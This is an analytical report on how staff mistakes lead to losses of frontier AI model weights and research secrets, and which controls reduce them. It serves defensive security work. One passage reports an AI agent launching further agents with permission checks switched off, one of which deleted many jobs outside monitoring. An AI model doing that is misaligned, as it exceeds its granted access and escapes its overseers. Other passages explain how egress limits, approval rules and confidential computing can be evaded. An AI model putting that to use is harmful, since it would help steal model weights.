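Security researchers search the internet for open folders and exposed keys and gain customers or reputation by publishing what they find, while spies try to keep their thefts secret. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent groups go undiscovered for years. It warns that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate how common and feasible the advanced methods are. The SolarWinds hackers had about 14 months of undetected access, according to 80,000 Hours, even though their malicious update reached 18,000 organisations.

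This effect could be large. Suppose mistakes expose ten secrets and spies steal another ten. If eight of the exposures become public but only one of the thefts does, error will account for 89 per cent of the known cases but only half of all cases.

Miller reports a security expert's comment that if a random online forum could access Mythos, China already had. The expert offered no evidence, but nothing in the public record could refute the claim either.

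The record may also understate error, because companies do not have to report near misses. If an engineer leaves a folder of weights open to the internet and a colleague closes it an hour later, the public will probably never hear of it. Leaving out near misses does not directly change error's share of losses, but with so few known losses of weights, near misses would be the best evidence of how often a mistake could have led to one.

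Companies also tend to keep the details of real breaches to themselves. Verizon complains of a "culture of secrecy" that often leaves its analysts without the specifics of a case. Fireworks, for example, announced that someone had misused its credentials but did not explain how the credentials got out, so any mistake behind the theft remains undisclosed.

These distortions bias the estimate in opposite directions, by unknown amounts. For weights, hidden thefts probably distort it more, because states have the motive and skill to conceal them. For research secrets, it is harder to guess which distortion is larger, because a careless remark at a conference also leaves no trace.

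### Allowing for the attacker's other routes

Even a perfect count of errors would not show how many losses a company could avoid by eliminating them, because some attackers would find another way in. A simple formula takes this into account:

share of losses prevented = *f* × (1 − *s*)

Here *f* is the share of losses that involve a staff error at any point, and *s* is the chance that the attacker would succeed by another route without that error. If 62 of 100 losses involved an error, and the attackers in those 62 would have succeeded anyway in one case out of five (*s* = 0.2), removing the errors would prevent about 50 losses. If that figure were nine out of ten (*s* = 0.9), it would prevent only about 6.

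The 0.62 is Verizon's figure for the human element in breaches at organisations of every kind, used here as a rough stand-in for staff error. No comparable figure exists for frontier labs. The two values of *s* are illustrative, and nobody has measured *s* for any class of attacker.

A simple model can still show how such values might arise. RAND points out that different kinds of attack can often act as independent paths to the weights, so strong protection against one does not make up for a gap in another. Suppose an attacker has *k* other routes, each with an independent chance *q* of working. Then *s* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. If *q* is 10 per cent, an attacker with two other routes has a 19 per cent chance of success, and one with 22 has a 90 per cent chance. An amateur might be able to try two routes, while a state can try most of those on RAND's list.

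The routes are not fully independent in practice. A company with a good security team tends to be strong on many of them, so an attacker who fails on one is more likely to fail on the others. For the same average chance per route, this makes *s* lower than the formula gives.

The table shows how the share of losses prevented depends on both numbers.

| | *s* = 0.2 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
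| *f* = 0.30 | 24% | 15% | 3% |
| *f* = 0.62 | 50% | 31% | 6% |
| *f* = 0.90 | 72% | 45% | 9% |

When *s* is high, *f* has little effect. At *s* = 0.9, removing errors would prevent only 10 per cent of losses even if every loss involved one. *f* is also less uncertain than *s*. Among the industries Verizon reports on separately, the human element ranges from 54 per cent of breaches in healthcare to 68 per cent in education. At *s* = 0.2, that difference raises the share of losses prevented only from 43 to 54 per cent. If the attacker is a state, it therefore matters little whether people are involved in 60 or 90 per cent of breaches.

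Expert estimates of *s* for the most capable attackers span almost its whole range. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that some experts thought standard industry practice would stop even the best state operations, which would put *s* near zero at a company that followed it without mistakes. Others thought nothing physically possible would stop them, which would put *s* at one. Nevo's own view still leaves a wide range. He considers the first position clearly wrong, given the attacks already known, and the second slightly overstated, since states are known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them.

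The formula also treats all errors alike, but a sole-cause error, such as publishing the file by mistake, involves no attacker who could switch to another route, so preventing the error prevents the loss. Suppose 8 of the 62 losses are of this kind, roughly Verizon's share for the Miscellaneous Errors pattern, and attackers could switch routes only in the other 54. At *s* = 0.9, removing the errors then prevents about 13 losses instead of 6. At *s* = 0.2, treating sole-cause errors separately makes almost no difference.

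### Why the shares can exceed 100 per cent

Even if error's share is 50 per cent, other measures may be able to prevent more than the remaining 50, because one breach can belong to several categories. Verizon's latest report puts the human element at 62 per cent of breaches, third parties at 48 per cent and ransomware at 48 per cent, which adds up to 158 per cent.

The same holds for prevention. If 100 thefts each required both a leaked key and a network that let the data out, and the thieves had no other route, then eliminating leaked keys would have prevented all 100, and so would blocking the data from leaving. A company that had already taken one of these measures would have gained nothing from the other in these cases. Vendors' claims about how much of the risk their products remove therefore cannot be added together.

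### Weighting by attacker and by harm

A lab's average depends on who causes the losses. The next table keeps *f* at 0.62 and uses invented values for everything else. Harm per loss is measured relative to a theft by an amateur.

| Attacker | Share of losses | *s* | Losses prevented | Harm per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 and OC2 | 50% | 0.2 | 50% | 1 |
| OC3 | 30% | 0.5 | 31% | 3 |
| OC4 | 15% | 0.8 | 12% | 10 |
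| OC5 | 5% | 0.95 | 3% | 30 |

With these numbers, removing staff error would prevent 36 per cent of the losses but only 17 per cent of the harm. The share of harm is lower because the attackers who do the most damage are also the best at finding another route.

Changing the assumptions moves the results as follows:

| Change | Losses prevented | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 17% |
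| States (OC4 and OC5) cause half the losses, split 30% and 20%, and amateurs cause 20% | 24% | 9% |
| *f* is 0.9 for OC1 and OC2, and 0.3 for OC5 | 47% | 19% |
| A theft by an amateur does 10 units of harm instead of 1 | 36% | 34% |

The last row reflects a disagreement about which thefts would do the most harm. One view is that theft by a rival state is the worst outcome. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a key adversary with stolen weights could erase what may be years of technological advantage and make an AI race worse. But a state has reasons to keep the weights to itself, whereas a hobbyist may post them online, where anyone can copy them, including other states.

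Bengio and colleagues expect stolen weights to pose risks similar to those of openly released weights, possibly without any mitigations, because a thief has no reputation or legal position to protect. If widespread misuse is the main worry, a leak by an amateur could be as harmful as a theft by a state, and staff mistakes matter much more.

A rival that wants to catch up gains less from weights that a newer model will soon surpass, so a control that delays the theft by a year may be worth a lot even if the attacker eventually succeeds. Nevo is more concerned about someone using a model to do something terrible, and a stolen model is no less useful for that because the developer has since trained a better one. The formula counts a late theft as a full loss.

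The OC3 row probably overstates the benefit of preventing errors, because that class includes employees who steal. RAND's second security level is not meant to stop insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The experts it consulted broadly agreed that insiders are a significant danger. Labs also differ in how well they can resist this class. Some have committed to securing their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, according to Bengio and colleagues, and others have made no public security commitments.

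### Separate results for weights and research secrets

Mistakes that alone cause a loss are probably a tiny part of the risk to a closed lab's weights, but a much larger part of the risk to its research secrets. Weights and secrets differ most in this respect. For comparison, error is the sole cause of 29 per cent of the personal data breaches that Australian organisations must report.

The next table assumes the same total for both assets, with error involved in 62 per cent of losses, and changes only the mix.

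| | Weights | Research secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Losses with error as sole cause | 2% | 32% |
| Losses with an enabling error | 60% | 30% |
| Prevented if *s* = 0.5 | 32% | 47% |
| Prevented if *s* = 0.9 | 8% | 35% |

For weights, the result depends almost entirely on who the attacker is. Few amateurs could copy terabytes out of a frontier lab, even with a leaked password, so successful thieves are likely to be criminal groups, insiders or states. That favours the higher value of *s* and a result closer to 8 per cent than to 32.

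The 60 per cent for enabling errors is plausible even for such capable attackers, because stealing weights takes many steps. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a real campaign will typically combine several kinds of attack. If a theft has five stages and there is a 20 per cent chance at each that the attacker exploits a mistake, 67 per cent of thefts will involve at least one. An investigator would then find human error in most cases, even if the attacker could have managed every stage without it.

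For research secrets, the result stays above a third at either value of *s*, because there is no attacker behind the sole-cause leaks. This makes the case for error much stronger than it is for weights, but the 32 per cent assumes that no loss occurs when a researcher changes jobs and uses what they remember. If that counts as a loss, and the researcher knew the information was secret, total losses grow and error's share shrinks.

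Second, other labs may discover the same thing independently. If a competitor would have found a technique in three months anyway, preventing the leak saves only three months of advantage. The average leak is therefore likely to do much less harm than the theft of a frontier model's weights, and a lab could suffer many leaks before their combined harm equaled that of one theft.

The lab also partly controls *s*. Nevo describes security as roughly a weakest-link game, in which the most important route to improve is the least defended one. If a lab prevents mistakes but neglects everything else, determined attackers will switch to another route. If it closes enough of the other routes to bring *s* down from 0.9 to 0.5, preventing staff mistakes would avert 32 per cent of weight losses instead of 8.

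## Controls on accounts, credentials and releases

Training lowers phishing clicks by a couple of percentage points at most, so to reduce losses from staff mistakes, a lab mainly needs controls that still work when someone is tired, rushed or deceived. The table ranks six controls, starting with the one that depends least on people acting correctly.

| Control | What still depends on staff |
|---|---|
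| Security key at login | The help desk must not give an impostor a new key |
| Credentials that soon expire | Somebody must delete the old permanent ones |
| Storage that is private by default | Nobody must open it by hand |
| Check on the finished release | Somebody must keep the list of permitted files narrow |
| Key scanning that developers can bypass | Every developer who gets a warning must judge it correctly |
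| Blameless incident reporting | Staff must volunteer their own mistakes |

### Security keys

A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. When an engineer registers it with a website, the key creates a pair of linked codes. The site stores one, and the other never leaves the device. At each later login, the site sends a random number, the browser adds the web address of the open page, and the key signs both with the code it made for that address.

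A fake login page has a different address from the real one, even if the two look identical. The engineer's security key has no credential for the fake address, so it does not approve the login. Forwarding the random number that the real site issues for each login does not help the attacker, because the browser still gives the key the fake page's address. An engineer who is fooled can therefore give away only a password.

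Google's *New research* (2019) reports a year-long study, conducted with two American universities, of how well different login checks protected Google users. A code sent by text message blocked 96 per cent of bulk phishing and 76 per cent of targeted attacks. A prompt on the user's phone blocked 99 per cent of bulk phishing and 90 per cent of targeted attacks. None of the users who relied only on security keys fell for targeted phishing during the study. Google did not say how many of these users there were, and people who choose security keys are probably more careful than average, so the true failure rate may not be zero.

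Even with a 90 per cent block rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. Some of the groups Google studied charged about $750 to break into an account, which is within an amateur's budget (OC1).

Security keys can block an attacker who has stolen an employee's password. In the summer of 2022, at least 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare received text messages within a minute, with a link to a fake login page that could relay both passwords and one-time codes (Cloudflare, 2022). Three employees entered their passwords. The attacker tried to log in with them but failed because Cloudflare required a security key for every application.

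Employees of Twilio, which provides messaging services to other companies, received similar texts, and some entered their credentials. The attackers got into internal tools and affected the accounts of 209 customers, according to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022). Twilio later gave security keys to all its staff. Cloudflare's logs recorded attempts in which the password was correct and the key requirement blocked the login, so the keys made the difference in at least those attempts. They may not explain all of the difference in outcome between the two companies, which could have differed in other ways, and Cloudflare also responded within minutes.

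### Stolen sessions and account recovery

A security key protects the login but not the session token issued afterward, which malware on the computer can copy. The fake page used against Cloudflare employees was also set up to install remote-control software, which would have let the attacker use a computer whose owner had already logged in. None of the employees reached that step, and Cloudflare says its other software would have blocked the installation.

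Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024), from a company that sells cloud monitoring, describes another way around the login. The victim logs in on the genuine site, then approves a malicious app's request to read their email. An administrator can block unapproved apps, though Datadog saw some intruders turn such restrictions off. Once inside, intruders seldom need a software flaw to extend their access. In Verizon's latest data, 83 per cent of the incidents in which intruders extended their access involved no such flaw, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026).

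Account recovery is probably a bigger weakness, because people lose keys and phones. In one of Google's experiments, 38 per cent of users did not have their phone when the login page asked for it. A company therefore needs a fallback, which an attacker can target instead. Google found that questions such as where the user last signed in stopped as little as 10 per cent of phishing. If a help desk resets logins for anyone who can answer such questions, the security key adds little protection.

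The phone call that reportedly let Scattered Spider into MGM exploited this kind of fallback. Such calls now matter more. Verizon found that pretexting was the first step in 6 per cent of breaches in its 2026 data, and that in tests, lures sent by voice or text succeeded 40 per cent more often than emails. The intruders at Twilio also registered their own devices on 93 accounts of Authy, Twilio's app for login codes.

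Adding a device to an account should therefore be as hard as logging in. A lab could give each employee two security keys and replace lost ones only in person. A researcher who loses both while travelling might then lose a day or two of work, which seems acceptable for anyone with access to model weights.

Security keys also protect only the accounts that require them. Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft through a forgotten test account with no second login step. Suppliers are often slow to close such gaps. Only 23 per cent of the third-party organisations in Verizon's data had fully fixed missing or badly secured second login steps on their cloud accounts.

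### Credentials that expire

Programs usually log in with a stored key that works until somebody cancels it. A company can instead give a program a new credential each time it runs. For example, the system that builds the company's software sends the cloud provider a signed statement of which job is running. The provider checks the signature and returns a credential that expires after a short time, perhaps an hour. The developer then has no permanent key to paste into the code.

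Short-lived keys limit the damage when people leak them. Most of the working keys that GitGuardian found in 2022 still worked four years later. If they had expired after an hour, they would have been useless to anyone who found them the next day. xAI's leaked key would also have stopped working long before anyone acted on the warning. Expiry gives less protection against a thief who watches uploads continuously.

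Published figures show how many companies use short-lived credentials, but not how many breaches this prevents. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) looked at customers that build software on GitHub and run it in a large cloud. On Amazon's cloud, 54 per cent used only short-lived credentials for this, up from 37 per cent two years earlier. The share was 22 per cent on Google's cloud and 5 per cent on Microsoft's. Another 52 per cent of the Microsoft group used both short-lived and permanent credentials, which helps much less than it seems to, because a thief needs only one permanent key.

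Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Amazon Web Services user accounts with an access key more than three years old rose from 20 to 30 per cent. GitGuardian says organisations keep old keys for fear of outages, because replacing a key can break any program that still uses the old one. Microsoft stopped replacing its signing keys for the same reason, and the hacking group Storm-0558 later used one of them.

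Defaults also affect whether organisations use permanent keys. Microsoft's cloud service for AI models creates them automatically, and 97 per cent of the organisations using it leave that setting unchanged. Only 17 per cent of those using Amazon's equivalent have permanent keys for it. Differences between the two groups of customers may explain some of the gap, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of Microsoft's customers deliberately chose permanent keys.

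A short-lived credential gives no protection while a thief controls the machine that receives it. Datadog reports that the Shai-Hulud family of malware, which spreads through software packages, steals both short-lived and permanent credentials. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analysed data stolen from 6,943 machines by one version of the malware and found that 59 per cent were build servers, the machines that most need access to a company's cloud. A company can reduce this risk by making credentials work only from its own accounts or networks. By 2026, 55 per cent of the organisations Datadog studied on Amazon's cloud had some form of this restriction, up from 40 per cent a year earlier.

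### Storage that is private by default

Outsiders look for open cloud storage. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023) reports on decoy storage folders that researchers set up to record who visited. Folders named after companies attracted the most scanning and abuse. Visitors downloaded files, deleted some and uploaded malware. In eight cases, they used login instructions found in a folder to try to enter a server.

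Amazon began blocking public access to new storage folders in April 2023, and Microsoft did the same for new storage accounts that November. Datadog's surveys of its customers allow a rough comparison of the following year.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft storage folders open to the public | 5% | 2.6% |
| Amazon storage folders open to the public | 1.5% | 1.48% |
| Amazon storage folders covered by a block on public access | 73% | 79% |

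The fall in the share of open folders at Microsoft is consistent with the change of default. By 2024, 42 per cent of its folders were in accounts that blocked public access. If none had been a year earlier, and if the block had covered the same proportion of open and closed folders, the open share would have fallen from 5 to 2.9 per cent. But some customers had surely blocked access before 2023, and the mix of Datadog's customers may have changed, so the default probably explains only part of the fall.

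Amazon's figure hardly changed. Its new default took effect before Datadog published the 2023 figure, so the comparison may miss part of the effect. Many of the remaining open folders may also be open on purpose, for instance because they hold images for a website. Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, adds that the default does not cover folders created before April 2023, and that the use of blocks on public access is no longer growing much.

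A lab with old storage has to apply the block on public access to everything it owns. Amazon lets a company set a rule above all its accounts that refuses anonymous visitors, even if an engineer makes a folder public by mistake. Teams that publish material legitimately then need a separate service for it.

A private default does not stop someone from sharing files by another method, such as the link that opened Microsoft's private storage account. Every product the company uses also needs the default, including website software like that which exposed Anthropic's drafts.

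### Checks on the finished release

A company that publishes software can have a program inspect each package and block the upload if it contains anything unexpected. The simplest check compares the package with a list of permitted files. Many projects instead list the files to exclude, so they publish any file that nobody thought to list. If someone forgets a file on a permitted list, the published software will lack that file, and a test will probably reveal the problem before a customer does.

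According to The Hacker News, Anthropic called the Claude Code leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error" and promised measures to prevent another. The table lists the steps of that release in order.

| Step | Check | Would it have stopped the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff log in | Security key | No, they were entitled to log in |
| The build tool runs | Source maps switched off for public releases | Yes, the file would not have existed |
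| The tool assembles the package | List of permitted files | Yes, unless the list admitted a whole folder with the map in it |
| The package is complete | Scan for keys | No, it contained no credentials |
| The package is complete | Refusal of source maps and of sudden growth in size | Yes, the stray file took up 59.8 megabytes |
| Staff upload the package | Short-lived upload credential | No, the upload was authorised |
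| A reader follows the map to the code archive | Private storage | Yes if the map only pointed to the code, no if it also contained a copy |

Any one of three checks before the upload would have prevented the leak. Inspecting the complete package is probably the most valuable, because it works however the file got there. Switching off source maps protects the company only until somebody replaces the build tool or copies an old configuration. A colleague reviewing the code changes might well have missed the map, because the build tool creates it after the review.

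Nobody seems to have published leak rates with and without release checks, so the argument for them is based on how they work. They should add little work for staff. If a company makes 250 releases a year and the check wrongly stops 2 per cent, staff have to look at five packages. The danger is that an engineer with an urgent fix may override the check without looking at the package, so the override should at least show which file failed the check.

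A company can also vet the outside software it brings in. Datadog found that 60 per cent of organisations were running some outside software component less than a day after its release. It recommends waiting, because other users usually discover a hijacked component within a few hours. A one-day wait would have kept out the malicious Claude Code extension that Cursor's store offered for about 11 hours. But waiting also delays security fixes, which attackers can now quickly turn into exploits. A lab could let urgent fixes through sooner, but someone would have to decide which updates qualify.

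### Scanning for keys before publication

A key scanner works on the same principle but looks for credentials. When a developer uploads code, GitHub checks it for known key formats, such as the "sk-" at the start of OpenAI's keys. If it finds a match, it refuses the upload until the developer removes the key or overrides the block. GitHub calls this push protection and began switching it on for all public projects in February 2024, according to its *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024).

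Human review is an unreliable way to catch exposed keys. If a developer adds a key in one change and deletes it in the next, a reviewer who compares only the first and last versions of the code sees no difference, but the key remains in the project's history. *What are the Practices for Secret Management in Software Artifacts?* (2022) found that practitioners advise against relying on code review for this reason.

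The best before-and-after evidence comes from GitGuardian, a competitor of GitHub. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) shows that leaks of OpenAI keys and one type of GitHub key fell sharply after the block became the default. Leaks of passwords for the common databases MySQL and MongoDB did not fall noticeably, because those passwords have no fixed format. Leaks of Google keys rose, even though those keys do have a fixed format. GitGuardian has no commercial reason to praise GitHub's product, so its finding that the block worked for some keys is credible, but its emphasis on the failures deserves more caution.

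Scanning tools can be slow to cover new services, which is a particular problem for AI companies. GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys for DeepSeek's models in 2025. Its fastest-growing category that year was keys for OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models. GitHub began blocking OpenRouter keys by default only in June 2026, according to its *Secret scanning updates* (2026). Outside scanners may not recognise the format of a lab's internal keys, but many tools let a company add its own patterns.

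Across public GitHub, leaked keys rose by 34 per cent in 2025 while uploads rose by 43 per cent, so keys per upload fell by about 6 per cent. GitGuardian added 105 detectors that year, which would have raised its count of leaked keys, so the real fall may have been larger. The rate for uploads written with Claude Code fell from 31 keys per 1,000 uploads in August 2025 to 13 in December, about the same as for other developers' uploads. GitGuardian suggests that a newer model or better tools around it may be responsible.

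The only figures for the total number of leaks prevented are GitHub's own claims. GitHub's *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023) reported 17,000 in roughly the first year, and GitHub later claimed that the 2024 default had blocked millions of secrets. Not every blocked upload prevented a theft, because some of the strings were false alarms and others were keys to things nobody would steal.

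### False alarms and bypasses

*A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023), by Setu Kumar Basak and colleagues, found that GitHub's secret scanner had a precision of 75 per cent, meaning that a quarter of its alarms were false. The next most precise tool reached 46 per cent. Precision depends heavily on the code being scanned. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) tested three other scanners on about 290,000 lines of code from four real projects. The scanner that had been least precise on artificial examples raised the fewest alarms on this code, but all ten were false.

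*Why secret detection tools are not enough* (Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2022) examines how developers at an American software company with more than 1,000 engineers responded to warnings that their code might contain secrets such as keys. The company's scanner blocked suspicious uploads, but developers could override it by adding a special phrase. They classified half of the warnings as false alarms. They also overrode warnings they believed were correct, because they were short of time, thought the risk was low or could not easily remove the key from the project's history.

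A more precise scanner would therefore solve only part of the problem. The company also ran a second scan after the upload, which recorded the keys that developers had let through. By contrast, GitHub's standard protection produces no alert when a user overrides it unless protection is also switched on for the project, according to GitHub's *About push protection*. Project protection is off by default, so a lab should switch it on and have someone other than the developer read the alerts.

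A filter that removes false alarms may also dismiss real keys. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* reports that a new AI filter removed 76 per cent of a set of customer-confirmed false alarms. Because the set contained only false alarms, the test did not measure how many real keys the filter would dismiss. GitHub gives no figure for this and says only that detection stayed strong.

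Scanning source code also misses keys stored elsewhere. *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection* (2025) found that cloud keys in open-source Android projects were disproportionately in files generated by build tools. GitGuardian found about 100,000 working keys in public Docker images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Among its corporate customers, 28 per cent of leaks began outside code, in chat messages, support tickets and internal documents. Scanning the complete package would catch the keys in build files and images, but finding those in messages requires a separate tool.

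### Reporting without blame

Automatic checks catch only the mistakes that somebody foresaw. A company depends on staff to report the rest, including those that did no harm. If an engineer finds that a folder of weights has been open for an hour, closing it removes the immediate danger, but reporting it also lets the security team check whether anyone downloaded the files and whether the template used to create the folder left others open.

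An engineer who expects punishment has a good reason to fix a mistake without reporting it. In the United States, pilots can report their own errors to a confidential scheme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. These protections do not cover crimes. A lab could likewise protect a researcher who admits to copying weights to a laptop for the weekend, but not an employee who sells them.

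There is little evidence that blame-free reporting works in computer security. At Cloudflare, employees began to report phishing texts within about a minute, and the company did not reprimand the three who had entered their passwords. It credits a "paranoid but blame-free culture". But this is one company's account of itself, and Cloudflare identified the three from its login records, so the case does not show that they came forward because they felt safe.

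Rahman and colleagues offer a small piece of independent evidence that fear suppresses reports. In their trial surveys, some developers were nervous about answering in case they were blamed for security problems, so the researchers made the final survey anonymous. This does not show how many more reports a blameless policy would produce.

The number of mistakes that staff report is a poor measure of security. Suppose staff make 40 mistakes in one year and report 4, then make 30 the next year and report 15. Reports have nearly quadrupled although mistakes have fallen by a quarter. A manager who treats each report as a failure would conclude that security had got worse, and staff would soon learn to report less.

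Reports also take time to handle. Cloudflare's security team works around the clock, and more than 90 per cent of the reports it receives turn out to be harmless. A lab that invites reports needs enough people to read them, or it may fail to act on a warning, as OpenAI did before its models broke into Hugging Face.

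## Controls on the weights themselves

Staff at a lab with security keys and release checks will still make mistakes, so the lab also needs controls that keep a single mistake from leading to the loss of a model's weights. In 2024 RAND urged frontier companies to gather all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access to them, harden the interfaces people use to run a model, and encrypt the weights even while a processor is using them. RAND thought companies could do most of this within about a year if they made it a priority, but found that they had not yet done it comprehensively.

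### Fewer copies, fewer people

Every copy of the weights needs its own correct settings. If each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of a mistake that exposes it, a lab with five copies has about a 5 per cent chance of at least one exposure that year, and a lab with 50 has about a 39 per cent chance.

In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry task force on defending AI against states, said that researchers' own hardware and laptops sometimes still held weights. According to Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, its cloud systems now block weights from being written to storage outside its security perimeter. This would stop an engineer from putting a closed model in a general storage account for an outside tester, unless somebody had added that account to the approved locations. The control does nothing about copies that left earlier.

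A company that sells its models widely needs more than one copy of the weights. Anthropic offers its leading models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so it probably needs the weights in more than one company's data centres. It requires partners that run its models to have controls equivalent to its own, but the partners' staff can also make mistakes.

Reducing the number of people with access mainly helps against stolen logins. If a phished employee has no permission to read the weights, neither does a thief using that employee's login. Anthropic has not published how many accounts kept standing access (permission that works at any time) after its cuts in 2026.

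This control fails when permissions spread without anyone noticing, for instance when a new employee joins a group that has had access to the weights for years. AI agents make this harder to track. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's document, describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

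Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee's use nor the extra agents, and staff found out only because of the deletion. Nothing suggests that the agents touched any weights. But an agent that had copied files instead of deleting jobs might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks.

### Interfaces that keep the file out of reach

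Anthropic's public history of its safety policy includes an October 2024 plan to give researchers good tools without direct access to the weights (Anthropic, 2026). With such a tool, a researcher might have a server retrain a model on new examples. The server reads the weights and returns the results. If the researcher then uploads the wrong folder to a public site, the upload exposes the results but not the model.

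A leaked key to a narrow interface also does less damage, as with xAI's key. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the contractors used models outside their assigned work and could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They took no weights, and Anthropic shut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out.

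Researchers who study how a model works internally need the numbers that pass between its layers as well as its answers, and these numbers can reveal the weights. A layer's main step multiplies a list of input numbers by a grid of weights. If a researcher can feed in a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, the output is exactly one column of the grid. Moving the 1 to a different position each time recovers a grid with 10,000 columns in 10,000 requests.

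An interface for this kind of research must therefore limit how much it returns. A developer could also defeat that limit through a simpler mistake, such as forgetting to remove a debugging function that saves the whole model to a file.

### Two-person authorisation

Under two-person authorisation, no employee can open the weights alone. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's process. An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key and writes a justification, and a second person must then approve the request. The permission expires automatically, so nobody has to remember to withdraw it.

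Requiring a second person to approve a request gives the lab a chance to stop a thief who controls one account, or an honest engineer who is about to make an unnecessary copy, but only if the second person reads the request. In a related setting, Anthropic has found that people often don't read such requests carefully. Its employees review many of the commands that its coding agent proposes, and this review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. Anthropic's explanation is that almost every command is harmless, so people stop paying attention.

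Someone who approves 20 routine requests for weights every week may well start approving them without much thought. If that person approves everything, the control still leaves a record and ends access on time, but it prevents very little. Narrow interfaces help by reducing the number of requests, so that each one is unusual enough to get some thought.

A lab can also defeat the approval rule by leaving a way around it, such as an automated backup account that can read the weights without approval. A thief who controls an employee's computer can wait until a colleague approves a genuine request, then use that access. Anthropic limits this risk by making privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour and by rejecting sensitive operations from unapproved network locations.

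### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit makes stealing weights slow because the files are large. The time to send a file, in seconds, is its size in bits (eight per byte) divided by the speed in bits per second. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte. The table compares it with a 44-gigabyte model, the size of the leaked Miqu file, and with the 60-megabyte file that exposed Claude Code.

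| Speed limit | One-terabyte model | 44-gigabyte model | Claude Code file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 6 minutes | Half a second |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 9.8 hours | 48 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 4.1 days | 8 minutes |

At two bytes per weight, the large model would take twice as long. A thief could cut the 9.3 days to 5.8 by first rounding each weight to five bits, as in the Miqu file. The same limit does little to protect research secrets, as the last column shows.

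Anthropic introduced preliminary egress limits, which cap how fast data can leave its network, in May 2025, but did not publish the speeds. It expected to lower the limits until a thief could hardly take the weights undetected, even after breaking into much of the rest of its systems. For this work, the company had to find out how data was leaving its network, which also helped it detect attacks.

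Slowing a transfer helps only if somebody notices it before it finishes. If the security team has a 20 per cent chance of noticing on any given day, a thief who needs 2.2 hours has a 98 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed. That chance falls to 13 per cent for a thief who needs 9.3 days, and to about one in a billion for one who needs 93 days.

That last figure is much too optimistic, because the days are not independent. If the monitoring system cannot detect a particular connection on the first day, it will still miss the transfer on the ninetieth. The SolarWinds hackers had undetected access for about 14 months, long enough to send the terabyte more than four times at one megabit per second.

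The limit must also apply to the combined traffic from all servers that hold the weights. If there are 20 such servers and each may send 10 megabits per second, a thief who controls all of them can send a different piece from each and finish in 11 hours instead of 9.3 days.

A forgotten exception is perhaps the most likely way for the limit to fail. A lab has to move new weights between data centres, and it won't wait three months for each transfer. If an engineer opens a fast connection for the transfer and leaves it open, a thief could again copy the weights out in 2.2 hours. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing the exceptions to its controls as unfinished work. Someone who carries the file out on a hard drive avoids the limit altogether.

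A cap on total traffic is also less useful for a busy service. If a company sends its customers ten million tokens a second, at four bytes each, its normal traffic is 320 megabits per second, or a terabyte every seven hours. A cap high enough to allow that traffic could also allow a theft, so the company would have to cap each server separately or check what the servers send.

By October 2026 Anthropic had built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. The stated aim is to ensure that nobody has tampered with the outputs. The check might also expose a thief who hid pieces of the model in its outputs, because they would not match what the model should have produced.

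### Confidential computing

Companies routinely encrypt files on disks and networks, but a processor needs the weights in readable form to compute with them. On an ordinary server, anyone with full control of the machine can then copy them from memory. Confidential computing keeps the readable weights inside a protected area of the hardware.

When the machine starts, the hardware measures the software it is about to run and signs the result. A separate key server compares this measurement with a list of approved programs and releases the decryption key only if it finds a match. An administrator who accidentally saves the machine's memory to a public folder, or a cloud technician who opens the wrong machine, would then expose only encrypted data.

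Confidential computing fails if somebody approves a program that can export the weights, or leaves a spare decryption key in a log. The hardware can also have weaknesses. In October 2025, academic researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack is limited because it requires physical access to the machine, but confidential computing is most attractive to a lab that rents machines in someone else's building, where it cannot control who touches them.

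RAND found strong agreement in the industry that companies should introduce confidential computing, but considered this harder to do than its other urgent recommendations. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the measures they considered, and ranked a more ambitious idea, a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights, eighth. These rankings show what informed people want the field to work on, not how many thefts either measure would prevent.

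### What companies say they do

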